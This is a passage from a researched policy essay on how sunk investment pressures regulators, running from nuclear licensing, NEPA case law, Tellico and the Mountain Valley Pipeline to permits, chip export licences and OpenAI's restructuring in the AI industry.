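In Austria, Chancellor Bruno Kreisky campaigned for Zwentendorf, but voters rejected it by about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. At Shoreham, the settlement let the owner recover most of its costs from electricity customers, so shareholders no longer needed the plant to run. Together, the cases suggest governments find it easier to stop a finished plant when voters take responsibility for the decision or somebody compensates the owner.

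Utility Dive reported that Calvert Cliffs 3 was the first commercial reactor for which the NRC had upheld a licence denial. The licence was denied because EDF, a company controlled by the French state, owned the applicant, and US law forbids such foreign ownership. Utility Dive said the only earlier denial was in Louisiana and was later reversed, but the NRC's records show a reversed denial at Byron, in Illinois. If Utility Dive's report is otherwise right, the NRC had never finally refused an operating licence for a finished commercial reactor. By the White House's count, companies completed 133 reactors that the United States had authorised by 1978.

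Comparing the NRC's refusal rate with the FDA's exaggerates the NRC's leniency. The NRC has issued no final refusals for more than a hundred finished reactors, while the FDA turns down about 40% of new drugs. But NRC inspectors monitor a plant for years during construction and can order repairs long before the final decision. Owners of the worst plants also tend to withdraw before that decision. TIME counted 100 American cancellations between 1974 and January 1984, although many of those projects were far from getting an operating licence. A fair refusal rate would have to include plants that owners abandoned because they expected the NRC to refuse a licence, but owners' reasons are seldom that clear.

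### Deadlines for the AI boom

The United States later introduced combined licences, which settle most safety questions before construction, but companies can still choose the two-step route. In an executive order of 23 May 2025, President Donald Trump ordered deadlines for both kinds of review. The NRC must decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on keeping an existing one running. Trump justified the order partly by the electricity that AI and other energy-intensive industries need. The NRC had until November 2026 to put the deadlines into final rules.

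The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order enforces its deadlines by capping these fees. The agency would therefore lose income if a review ran too long, whereas the FDA keeps a drug company's application fee even if the FDA misses its goal date. The NRC can still meet a deadline by rejecting the application, and the drug studies have conflicting findings on whether deadlines lead to unsafe approvals.

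Trump also told the NRC in the order to consider nuclear power's benefits to the economy and national security as well as safety, which bears more directly on the 1961 case. An official who weighs those benefits will find a finished plant harder to refuse than a planned one, even though a reactor's benefits are different from its builder's sunk costs and the Atomic Energy Act still requires adequate protection of the public.

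In June 2025 Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause. The dismissal may have been unrelated to any particular reactor, but it showed the remaining commissioners that they could lose their jobs, which is a stronger threat than losing a bonus.

The government has also acquired a financial interest in the outcome. In October 2025 it announced a partnership with the owners of the reactor maker Westinghouse. The government would arrange financing and help obtain permits for at least $80 billion of new reactors, and could receive a share of the company's profits. The next month the Energy Department lent Constellation, a power company, $1 billion to restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which will supply Microsoft's data centres. The NRC has to judge whether that reactor is safe to run, while the Energy Department has an interest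 in the loan being repaid.

The closest successor to Fermi 1 is a reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, designed by TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates. Like Fermi 1, it is a sodium-cooled fast reactor following the two-step licensing route. TerraPower began work on the non-nuclear parts of the site in 2024, before it had a construction permit. NRC staff finished their safety review in December 2025, months ahead of their original schedule, and the commission approved the permit in March 2026. Meta has agreed to support further reactors of the same design to power its data centres.

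The Energy Department is paying up to half the cost of the Kemmerer plant, capped at about $2 billion. TerraPower still needs an operating licence, and the NRC will decide on it after the company and the government have spent most of that money.

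## Half-built dams, ports and pipelines in court

In the Fermi 1 case of 1961, the US Supreme Court let a company build a reactor before officials had made a full safety finding. By contrast, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), adopted nine years later, requires a federal agency to publish an environmental impact statement before it builds, funds or permits a project with significant environmental effects. The statement describes the likely harm and the alternatives.

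The agency may still choose the most harmful option, so NEPA can protect the environment only by changing officials' minds. It has little chance of doing so after they have committed themselves. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, applied this reasoning to nuclear licensing in 1971. It ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could not postpone environmental questions until a plant needed its operating licence, because by then construction would have narrowed the options and the inquiry would be "a hollow exercise".

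### Georges Bank and Sears Island

Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, took the idea further in *Massachusetts v. Watt* (1983), when he was a judge on the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. The case concerned an auction of drilling rights on 488 tracts near Georges Bank, a fishing ground off New England. After finishing its impact statement, the Interior Department had cut its estimate of the oil there from 1.73 billion barrels to 55.7 million, but it did not revise the statement.

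A new study was still warranted despite the lower oil estimate, because the harm would not shrink in proportion to the oil. The department now expected 0.3 major spills, down from ten, over 30 years, but only slightly less harm to fisheries. One alternative was to withdraw 207 tracts from the sale. The new estimate reduced the value of keeping them in from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $35 million, so Interior Secretary James Watt might have withdrawn them if he had known how much damage drilling there would still do.

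The government argued that the auction itself could do no harm, because the winners would need further permits before drilling and a court could cancel the sale later. Breyer replied that by then the oil companies would have put time and effort into their plans, and federal and state officials would have made plans around the leases. He called these steps links in "a chain of bureaucratic commitment". The First Circuit upheld the order stopping the auction, partly because delay would do little harm. There was an oil glut, and the government's lawyer thought the missing study would take 120 days.

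Nobody had drilled on those tracts yet, so the commitment that worried Breyer consisted mostly of plans. Construction was much closer to starting in the First Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989). Maine wanted to build a six-berth cargo port on Sears Island, 940 acres of uninhabited land, and needed a causeway to reach it. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, objected that the impact statement exaggerated demand and neglected a smaller expansion of the existing port across the water. Three federal environmental agencies broadly agreed. The trial judge refused to halt the work because the state could remove the causeway later.

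Breyer thought the judge had overlooked that suppliers, workers, local officials and neighbours would become attached to the project once it existed, and that businesses drawn by the new road would lobby to keep it. He wrote that, when the law permits, officials are less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than one barely started. He therefore counted this growing commitment as an environmental risk that a court must weigh when deciding whether to halt construction.

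A court's power to change a half-built project depends on the law involved. Breyer compared NEPA with an Alaskan land law that limits the damage officials may do to hunting and fishing grounds. A court can order an agency to change a half-built project under the Alaskan law, but under NEPA it can only make officials reconsider the project with a better report. Commitment is therefore most dangerous where a rule requires officials to consider a risk but sets no limit on how much of it they may accept.

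Breyer did not think courts must stop every project with a faulty review, and he sent the case back for the trial judge to weigh the harms again. He offered no data on how often commitment changes decisions, although his account fits the experiments on sunk costs. Sears Island itself is mixed evidence. Maine built the causeway but abandoned the cargo port in 1996. The causeway is still there, and in 2024 Governor Janet Mills chose the island for an offshore wind port.

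### Spending on an unfinished technology

The D.C. Circuit had already applied the idea to research spending in *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973). The AEC was developing a commercial version of the fast breeder, the type of reactor used at Fermi 1. It accepted that each test plant needed an impact statement, but argued that the programme as a whole did not, or at least not yet. Federal funding had risen from $90.3 million in fiscal 1971 to $130 million in fiscal 1972, and the AEC expected to spend more than $2 billion in future.

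Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that once a technology is commercially feasible, the investment in it "acts to compel" its use. By then the development costs are sunk, as they are for a finished plant, which favours going ahead. Wright also noted that this investment had slowed work on rival reactor designs, and that an agency promoting a technology may play down its dangers.

A study at the start of research would be guesswork, while one at the end would be accurate but too late to affect the decision. Wright proposed four questions for choosing the moment:

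- How likely is the technology to become commercially feasible, and how soon?
- How much useful information already exists about its effects and the alternatives?
- How far is the programme making irreversible commitments and closing off other options?
- How severe would the environmental effects be?

The AEC protested that it would need a crystal ball. Wright pointed out that it had already forecast the programme's economic benefits beyond the year 2000 and used those forecasts to persuade Congress to fund it. He saw no reason why it could not also forecast the radioactive waste.

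The court required a study but did not halt the programme. In 1983 Congress cancelled the planned demonstration plant at Clinch River, Tennessee, after the project had cost about $1.7 billion. The cancellation shows that heavy spending on development does not always make a technology commercially feasible, though it does not refute Wright, whose claim concerned technologies that had already reached that point. His questions would suit frontier AI well, but NEPA applies only to federal actions, so it does not cover a model that a company develops with its own money.

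### How the Supreme Court narrowed review

In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), a case about coal mining on the northern Great Plains, the Supreme Court held that an agency needs an impact statement only once it has made an actual proposal. The Court rejected a test, modelled on Wright's four questions, that would have let judges demand one earlier. An agency can therefore build up commitments while its plans are still informal.

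Breyer defended his approach again in 2008, when environmental groups tried to restrict the Navy's use of sonar to protect whales. *Dangerous Waters* (Kendall, 2009) describes the hearing, where Breyer argued that an uninformed decision is already much of the harm NEPA seeks to prevent, while Justice Antonin Scalia insisted on concrete harm. The Court ruled for the Navy without settling that disagreement, but it said that anyone seeking to halt a project before a full trial must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible.

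The largest recent change came in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. The D.C. Circuit had cancelled the railway's approval because its 3,600-page impact statement did not adequately cover the extra drilling and refining that would follow. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. In the majority opinion, excerpted in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". Under the ruling, judges must defer substantially to agencies on what to study, and agencies need not study separate projects that they do not regulate. An agency approving a gas pipeline could therefore probably leave out the effects of the data centre it would supply.

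Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) argues that the ruling applies more narrowly than its language suggests, because the railway board had no power over drilling. So far, lower courts have not read it narrowly. According to ACOEL, the D.C. Circuit has since written that the era of "searching NEPA review" is over, or should be. The government has also been shortening the reviews. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) reports that the White House withdrew its government-wide NEPA rules in February 2025, and that the Interior Department introduced a 28-day timetable for impact statements on some energy projects.

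Kavanaugh also wrote that a flawed impact statement need not void an approval unless there is reason to think a fuller one might lead the agency to refuse (quoted in part by the law firm Bracewell, 2025). This is hard to reconcile with Breyer's argument. The more committed an agency is, the less likely it is to change its mind, so under Kavanaugh's test its commitment becomes a reason to leave the approval in place. In 1983 the government argued that a new study could not have changed Watt's decision, and Breyer rejected that as an excuse for not doing one.

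There is a serious case for the narrower approach. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), an article by two lawyers at the Pacific Legal Foundation, argues that lower courts had turned a procedural duty into a barrier that often ended federal projects. The Utah railway won approval in December 2021, but construction had not begun when the Supreme Court ruled in May 2025.

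### Unlawful approvals left in force

American judges who find an approval unlawful usually cancel it, but they can return it to the agency for correction and leave it in force meanwhile, which lawyers call remand without vacatur. *Remand Without Vacatur in a Changing Environment* explains that the practice grew out of a worry that one minor mistake could derail an important set of rules. Since *Allied-Signal* (1993), the D.C. Circuit has weighed how serious the agency's errors are against how much disruption cancellation would cause. A company's spending can count as part of that disruption.

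In August 2024 the D.C. Circuit cancelled the approvals of two gas export terminals and a pipeline in Texas because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had skipped required steps in its environmental review. Seven months later, in *City of Port Isabel v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025), the same judges restored the approvals. The companies had given more detail about the contracts, financing and thousands of jobs at stake, and one terminal was due to supply about 6% of current world demand for liquefied gas. The judges still held that the commission had acted unlawfully, but they now thought the missing steps were less fundamental and the disruption from cancelling the approvals too great.

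The D.C. Circuit warned in *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (2021) against giving agencies a reason to "build first and conduct comprehensive reviews later". The Army Corps had let the Dakota Access oil pipeline cross federal land at Lake Oahe without an impact statement, and oil was already flowing when the court ruled. According to *D.C. Circuit Upholds Vacatur and Remand of Dakota Access Pipeline Easement*, the judges upheld the cancellation of the permission to cross but reversed an order to stop the pipeline, so it kept running without the required permission.

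Mindock (2026), in *A decade on, Standing Rock Sioux Tribe sues*, reports that the Dakota Access Pipeline received final approvals this year that nearly doubled its capacity. The pipeline runs under the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe's only source of drinking water. The tribe sued again in October (KFGO, *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe files lawsuit to shut down Dakota Access Pipeline*, 2026). A company that starts its equipment before getting a permit, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis, may hope for similar tolerance.

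Judges sometimes leave an approval in force for reasons unrelated to investment. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner's *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)* lists three appeals that year about the remedy, and the judges did not cancel the agency's decision in any of them. In one, cancellation would have left the winning plaintiffs worse off than before they sued.

Timing may matter more in oil leasing. In 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found the environmental review for an offshore lease sale unlawful but left the sale in force. Breyer's court, by contrast, had been able to act before the auction in its case.

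IFP's *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* discusses a proposal to make this the only remedy under NEPA. An agency would have 180 days to correct its review while the project continued. Critics object that judges could no longer hold agencies to account, even in extreme cases.

### Investment-backed expectations

Sunk investment also matters in property law. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and courts sometimes treat a strict regulation as a taking. In *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), the Supreme Court said that judges should consider, among other things, how far a rule interferes with the owner's "distinct investment-backed expectations". Penn Central owned Grand Central Terminal and wanted to build an office tower above it, but the city refused, to protect the landmark. The city won, partly because Penn Central could keep running the station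 as before.

The doctrine seldom prevents a refusal, but it helps decide whether the government must compensate investors for one. Compensation gives investors less reason to fight for approval, as the settlement at the Shoreham nuclear plant did, but a government short of money may approve a project to avoid paying. Planning law in many states goes further, often giving a builder who has spent heavily in good faith reliance on a valid permit the right to finish even if the rules change.

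A warning given before the investment weakens the owner's claim. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the pesticide maker Monsanto objected to the government's use and disclosure of its safety data. The Supreme Court held that the company could reasonably expect secrecy for earlier data submitted under a promise of confidentiality, but not for data it submitted after Congress changed the law to allow disclosure.

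### The Tellico Dam

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power and development agency, began building the Tellico Dam in 1967. In 1973 a biologist found a small fish called the snail darter in the river, and a few months later Congress passed the Endangered Species Act. The government listed the fish as endangered in 1975, but the TVA kept building.

When opponents sued in 1976, the project was about 80% complete. The TVA had spent $78 million and would lose $53 million of it if the project stopped. The trial judge agreed that the reservoir would probably destroy the darter's habitat, but refused to halt a project so near completion. The Supreme Court halted it in 1978 by six votes to three. Unlike NEPA, the Endangered Species Act forbade the harm outright, and Chief Justice Warren Burger found no exception for projects already under way. Justice Lewis Powell, who dissented, predicted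 that Congress would change the law.

Congress first created a committee of senior officials who could exempt a project from the Act, and told it to consider Tellico. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt it. Its staff had compared the benefits of finishing the project with only the remaining costs, and estimated a loss of roughly $700,000 a year, counting the value of the farmland the reservoir would flood. Charles Schultze, President Jimmy Carter's chief economist, observed that finishing the project would not pay even though it was 95% complete.

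That June, Representative John Duncan of Tennessee added an exemption for the dam to a large energy and water spending bill, and the House accepted it in under a minute without debate. The Senate rejected the exemption at first, then approved it 48 to 44 in September. Carter signed the bill, and the TVA closed the dam's gates in November. The fish survived in other rivers, and the government took it off the endangered list in 2022.

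Tellico is a better example of escalation than most half-finished projects, because the committee had found that even finishing the dam was a poor investment. But the money already spent was only one reason for Congress's vote. The TVA disputed the committee's finding, Tennessee's politicians wanted the development, and many people found it absurd to stop a dam for a three-inch fish.

### The Mountain Valley Pipeline

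Developers began building the Mountain Valley Pipeline, a 303-mile gas pipeline through West Virginia and Virginia, in 2018. The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for the region, repeatedly cancelled its federal permits, including twice in early 2022, when most of the pipe was in place. The expected cost rose from about $3.5 billion to $6.6 billion.

In June 2023, Congress approved all the remaining federal permits in a law that raised the debt limit. The law gave the Army Corps 21 days to issue its permits and barred courts from reviewing the approvals. The Fourth Circuit halted construction again in July, but the Supreme Court lifted the Fourth Circuit's orders within weeks. The pipeline opened in June 2024.

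The developers stressed that the pipeline was almost finished, but Congress cited the need for gas and reliable supplies to justify its decision. A political deal is also a simpler explanation than sunk costs. Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia, whose vote the Democrats needed in 2022, had won their leaders' support for the pipeline when he agreed to back their climate law.

Judges had ruled against both projects, as had the committee at Tellico. Congress then yielded to the pressure and allowed each project in a bill it had to pass for other reasons. A strict rule may therefore shift the pressure from the official who applies it to the legislators who can change it. Where the law lets judges weigh disruption, as in the Texas gas case, the judges themselves may yield.

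Congress overrode the environmental permits for Mountain Valley but not the ordinary safety tests. In May 2024 a section of the pipe burst during a test with pressurised water, and the company had to replace it before any gas flowed.

### Lock-in on Dutch railways

In *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects*, Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2010) looked for similar pressure in two Dutch railway projects. The Betuweroute is a freight line from Rotterdam to Germany, and HSL-South is a high-speed passenger line. The researchers defined lock-in as decision-makers' escalating commitment to an ineffective course of action. They traced how officials had made decisions about each project and looked for four signs of lock-in: sunk time and money, a need to justify earlier choices, escalating commitment, and the loss of flexibility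 and alternatives.

They found lock-in on both lines. Officials had in effect decided to build well before the formal decision, when the cost estimates were much lower. The usual measure of cost overruns is therefore misleading, because it starts from the later, higher estimate. A review just before the formal decision may also come too late to influence it, which is the problem NEPA was meant to solve. After the formal decision, lock-in could keep officials committed to expensive designs.

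Two case studies cannot show how common lock-in is, or that these railways would have cost less without it. A researcher who knows that a project went badly may also see lock-in where officials were simply persistent. The Betuweroute was already notorious because its cost had risen from about €1.1 billion to €4.7 billion. Cantarelli and colleagues examined 78 Dutch transport projects in 2012 and found that costs came in below the estimate about as often as above it, though the average overrun was 16.5%.

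### Projects that never became famous

Court cases are even less typical than notorious railways. John Ruple and Kayla Race found that opponents challenged only about one in 450 NEPA decisions in court between 2001 and 2013, according to Columbia Law School. Danko and colleagues count only 18 NEPA cases that reached the Supreme Court, and the agencies won all of them.

This selection can mislead in both directions. A half-built project leaves little trace if officials wrongly approve it and nobody sues, and so does a bad project that an agency drops before construction. Kendall quotes the lawyer Robert Dreher, who thinks NEPA's most significant effect has been to deter agencies from proposing projects that could not survive public scrutiny. Governments also cancel projects that are well under way. In 1971 President Richard Nixon stopped a canal across Florida that was about a third complete,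 to protect the environment.

A better test would start with every project whose environmental review a court had found faulty. Researchers could record how much of each project was built when the court ruled, then see whether agencies were less likely to change their decisions on the more complete ones. They would also have to account for the possibility that the most complete projects were better to begin with.

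## Permits, export licences and consents for AI companies

In the Fermi 1 case, the reactor's owner and the government agreed that officials could not consider the investment when judging the plant's safety. On 10 December 2024, President-elect Donald Trump promised "fully expedited approvals and permits", including environmental ones, to anyone who invested at least $1 billion in the United States (Bloomberg, *Trump vows fast permits for those investing $1 billion in U.S*, 2024).

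Trump promised faster reviews, but he could not waive the law on his own. AP's *Making a $1B investment in the US?* noted that agencies would still have to conduct NEPA reviews. Environmental groups called the plan illegal, while the energy analyst Kevin Book thought it responded to a real problem, since both parties wanted to shorten reviews that take years. Trump repeated the offer in January 2025, when he announced that an Emirati developer planned to invest $20 billion in American data centres (E&E News' *Trump rails against ‘quagmire’ of enviro rules*). A company could qualify before it had sunk any money into a project, as with the later drug voucher for companies that promise American factories.

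### What became of the promise

The White House order *Establishing the United States Investment Accelerator*, which Trump signed on 31 March 2025, created a new office in the Commerce Department. Its job was to help investors of more than $1 billion get through federal regulation, and to reduce their regulatory burdens where the law allowed. The order did not change the legal test for any permit.

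The office soon turned to making deals. Hoffman (2026), in *Top Trump administration dealmaker Michael Grimes returns to Silicon Valley*, reports that it holds the government's stakes in Intel and two rare-earth companies, and would also manage hundreds of billions of dollars that Japan, Taiwan and South Korea have promised. Its director's official Commerce Department biography, *Andrew Silberstein*, credits the office with overseeing negotiations for more than $500 billion of projects but names no permit that it sped up. An office that owns part of a company and also helps that company get through regulation has a conflict of interest much like that of the old Atomic Energy Commission.

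The White House's order of 23 July 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, makes a project eligible for faster treatment if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million. A project also qualifies if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand. Because the order defines a data-centre project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts for AI, every such project qualifies whatever it costs. The spending threshold therefore matters only for related projects, such as power lines and chip factories.

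Agencies then carried out parts of the order:

- In January 2026 the Army Corps of Engineers made data centres eligible for its streamlined permits for work that disturbs wetlands and streams, as Willson (2026), in *Army Corps to offer streamlined water permits for data centers*, reports.
- In April the federal Permitting Council accepted its first data centre, a two-building expansion in Richmond, Virginia, into a programme called FAST-41 (Permitting Council (2026)). The owner expects to start construction by January 2028.
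- In June the council added a $33 billion AI campus in Ohio, planned to reach 10 gigawatts (Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026)).
- In July the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that its acid rain programme does not apply to power plants unconnected to the public grid (EPA (2026)).

FAST-41 gives a project a public timetable for its federal permits, but agencies can still refuse them. Mines have used it far more than data centres have, and made up 42 of the 62 projects added in fiscal 2025, according to the Permitting Council's *Annual Report to Congress* (2026). The government has made some procedures faster and less demanding, but none of these steps is evidence that an agency approved a project it would have refused from a smaller investor.

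Rivalry with China explains the policy better than a desire to win votes. The July order presents data centres as essential to American technological leadership, while Harder (2026), in *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers*, described the backlash against them as fierce and bipartisan when the administration loosened more rules in September 2026.

### Building before the air permit

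The EPA has also reconsidered a rule it adopted partly because it feared the pressure of sunk investment. The Clean Air Act requires a permit before anyone constructs a major new source of air pollution. The EPA's *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026) recounts how the agency has interpreted "constructs".

In 1978 an EPA official warned that it would be "extremely difficult to deny" a permit if refusal left part of a project idle. He wanted to prevent early construction rather than have a "white elephant" later, the phrase Justice Douglas had used in 1961. In 1995 the agency added that companies could get around the permit requirement by making a costly investment and then arguing that a refusal would unreasonably interfere with it. In 1996 it warned that "equity in the ground" could compromise officials' discretion and make it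 harder for citizens to challenge a permit.

In May 2026 the EPA proposed letting companies build the non-polluting parts of a site before they have a permit. These include concrete pads, utility connections, and foundations, walls and roofs not designed specifically for polluting equipment. The agency had already allowed similar work in September 2025 guidance, according to Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers*.

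The EPA now argues that the Act regulates things that emit pollution, whatever they cost, and that nothing suggests Congress was worried about the balance of power between regulators and applicants. Companies would build at their own risk. The agency did not dispute that early building puts pressure on officials, but it set that old concern aside "regardless of its merits", calling it a policy choice that the law did not require.

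The Natural Resources Defense Council and ten other groups read the law differently. Their *Joint Comments of Environmental and Public Health Groups* (2026) points out that in areas with polluted air, officials must compare alternative sites and sizes before granting a permit. That comparison means little once the company has built much of the plant on its preferred site. The NRDC Action Fund's campaign letter, *Help Stop Data Centers from Polluting Your Air*, goes further and says the pressure to approve a half-finished facility "becomes overwhelming", but it offers no evidence of how often officials give in.

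The EPA also asked for comments on whether to forbid companies from using "equity in the ground" arguments (Rakiewicz, 2026, *Proposed Revisions to “Begin Actual Construction” Definition*). Such a ban would have the same weakness as the one in the Fermi 1 case, because officials can feel the pressure without anyone mentioning it. Building early can also change which decision is correct, because officials may consider cost when they set some pollution limits. Congress heard in 1977 that equipment to remove sulphur from a plant's exhaust cost 25% less if the builder included it from the start. The proposal reduces this problem because companies would still need a permit before installing the polluting equipment itself.

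### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Elon Musk's company xAI installed gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, before it applied for an air pollution permit. The data centre opened in 2024 and ran partly on the turbines, which the Shelby County Health Department treated as temporary equipment that needed no permit for its first 364 days. In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 permanent turbines. That spring, the Southern Environmental Law Center published aerial photographs of 35 turbines at the site.

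In July 2025 the county permitted the 15 turbines, with limits on their emissions. By then xAI had spent billions of dollars on Colossus and its chips. Officials may have felt unable to refuse, or they may have judged that turbines with pollution controls would be cleaner than the ones already running. That comparison favours the company because its own unpermitted turbines had become the baseline, whereas an official considering the site in 2023 would have compared the 15 turbines with none.

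The company repeated the approach across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where turbines power a second data centre, Colossus 2. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) describes much of the sequence. In July 2025 the state regulator told xAI that turbines on trailers needed no permit if they stayed less than a year, because they counted as mobile and temporary. The company began installing them in August. In January 2026 Governor Tate Reeves announced that xAI would invest $20 billion in Southaven, and in March the state's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines.

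The exemption came before the turbines, so money sunk in them cannot explain it. Mississippi may have been trying to attract the larger investment, or its officials may have misread the law. In January 2026 the EPA rejected the idea that gas turbines could avoid permits by counting as mobile engines.

The civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 over at least 27 turbines in Southaven. On 30 October Judge Debra Brown let the case proceed. She accepted that the state had given xAI fair notice of its view, but held that this view did not bind the court. She also held that the turbines were not mobile sources. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

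The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. A single violation lasting a year would therefore cost at most about $45 million, or about 0.2% of the promised $20 billion. If the court counted 27 turbines as separate violations, the maximum for a year would be about $1.2 billion. A company that expected to pay the smaller sum might well choose to start early.

The strongest evidence of pressure in this case concerns enforcement after the turbines were running. The Justice Department asked to join the lawsuit in order to dismiss it (Law360, *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*). The court refused on 19 October. The department also filed its own claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it could end the case (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). It cited national security and the military's use of Grok,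 xAI's chatbot, and xAI told an appeals court that the military relied on Grok for targeting (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*). This argument rests on the military's dependence on a working system, so it would apply even if xAI could recover all the money it had spent.

### Chips for the United Arab Emirates

An American company needs a Commerce Department licence to export the most advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates. The department is supposed to decide on grounds of national security and foreign policy. In March 2025 the Emirates pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The country's annual output is about $540 billion (Fortune, 2025), so keeping the pledge would take about a quarter of its output every year.

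In May the US and the Emirates agreed that the Emirates could buy up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Each country was to match the other's investment dollar for dollar (Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*). The US then issued no licences under the deal for nearly five months (Arabian Business). In October it approved the sale of several billion dollars of chips to American customers, including Oracle, with projects in the Emirates (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025)). A US official said the approval came after the Emirates had made concrete plans for an equal investment in America (The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025)). The official would not give the amounts.

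The first licences excluded G42, an AI company backed by the Abu Dhabi government. In November the Commerce Department approved exports of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and Humain, a Saudi company. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* said both would have to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but gave no details.

The link between investment and approval is unusually explicit in the case of the United Arab Emirates, but little of the money was sunk. The US government used its power to refuse export licences as a bargaining tool, withholding them while the Emirates turned an investment pledge into plans. The safety risk is that officials may accept weaker security terms to secure the investment. Nobody outside the negotiations can check whether they have while the terms are secret.

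The administration says supplying the chips would keep China out of the Middle East, according to The Decoder's *USA approves billion-dollar Nvidia AI chip exports*. But in May a group of Senate Democrats called the Gulf announcements a "breathtaking rollback" of export controls that kept sensitive technology from adversaries (PC Gamer). Private interests are another possible explanation. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that, days before the inauguration, a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who chairs G42, had agreed to buy 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company for $500 million. The White House denied any conflict of interest.

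Such pledges are also hard to count. The Commerce Department advertises more than $9.94 trillion of investment commitments from its trade deals, but its own table adds up to $9.49 trillion, of which $1.4 trillion is foreign purchase orders.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a charity and later set up a company under the charity's control. To raise more money, it wanted to turn that company into a more conventional business. To do so, it needed to avoid opposition from the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it was based. They were legally responsible for making sure the charity's assets continued to serve its purpose of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity.

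In March 2025 OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investment company SoftBank. About $10 billion arrived that spring. SoftBank could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of the year, so the regulators' decision could affect how much OpenAI received. The money at risk was contracted but conditional, and nobody had spent it.

In May, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI dropped its plan to free the company from the charity's control. On 28 October, two months before the deadline, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California agreed not to oppose a revised plan. They obtained several safety conditions:

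- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The charity keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
- A safety committee of the charity can require precautions and stop the release of a model, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but may observe its board meetings.
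- The attorneys general receive advance notice of major changes in governance.

The attorneys general imposed conditions despite the deadline. The deadline may have strengthened their position, because OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion if they dragged out the case. They also had reasons to settle unrelated to SoftBank, since a court battle could have lasted years and ended with weaker conditions.

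Even so, one of Bonta's conditions suggests that the economy mattered too. He announced that OpenAI had promised to stay in California, a promise that does little to protect the charity's assets or the public's safety. The Wall Street Journal had reported in September that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving the state, although the company denied planning to leave.

The safety conditions also depend on people inside OpenAI. At first, every director of the charity except the safety committee's chair also sat on the company's board. Directors who know what a delayed release would cost will have to ignore it, much as nuclear officials had to ignore what a finished reactor had cost.

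### The data centres that officials stopped

Governments have also refused many AI projects. Data Center Watch, a research project run by the security company 10a Labs, estimated that local opposition had blocked $18 billion of American data centres and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. It estimated that about $24 billion was blocked and $74 billion delayed in the following three months. The news outlet Heatmap counted at least 25 projects cancelled after local opposition in 2025, about four times as many as in 2024.

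These sums are announced values, and neither tally measures how much developers had already spent. Most of the disputes, however, concerned zoning or similar permissions that a developer needs before it can build. In August 2025, for example, Tucson's city council unanimously refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a planned $3.6 billion data centre in Arizona. The developer had agreed to pay the county about $21 million for the land, or 0.6% of the project's value. After the refusal, the developer redesigned the project to use less water and continued outside the city, so a "blocked" project can still go ahead.

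The largest dispute concerned the Digital Gateway in Virginia, a plan for up to 37 data centres on about 2,100 acres. A judge voided its rezoning in August 2025 because the county had not given proper notice of the hearing, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in March 2026. Developers had spent years on the plan but had not built the data centres.

Lawmakers have also concentrated on future projects. By August 2026, New York had put a temporary moratorium on large new data centres, and restrictions had been proposed in dozens of other states, according to Axios' *Data center investors are overlooking the political risks*. Investors told Axios that they expected much of the opposition to fade after the November elections and that they could still build in other states.

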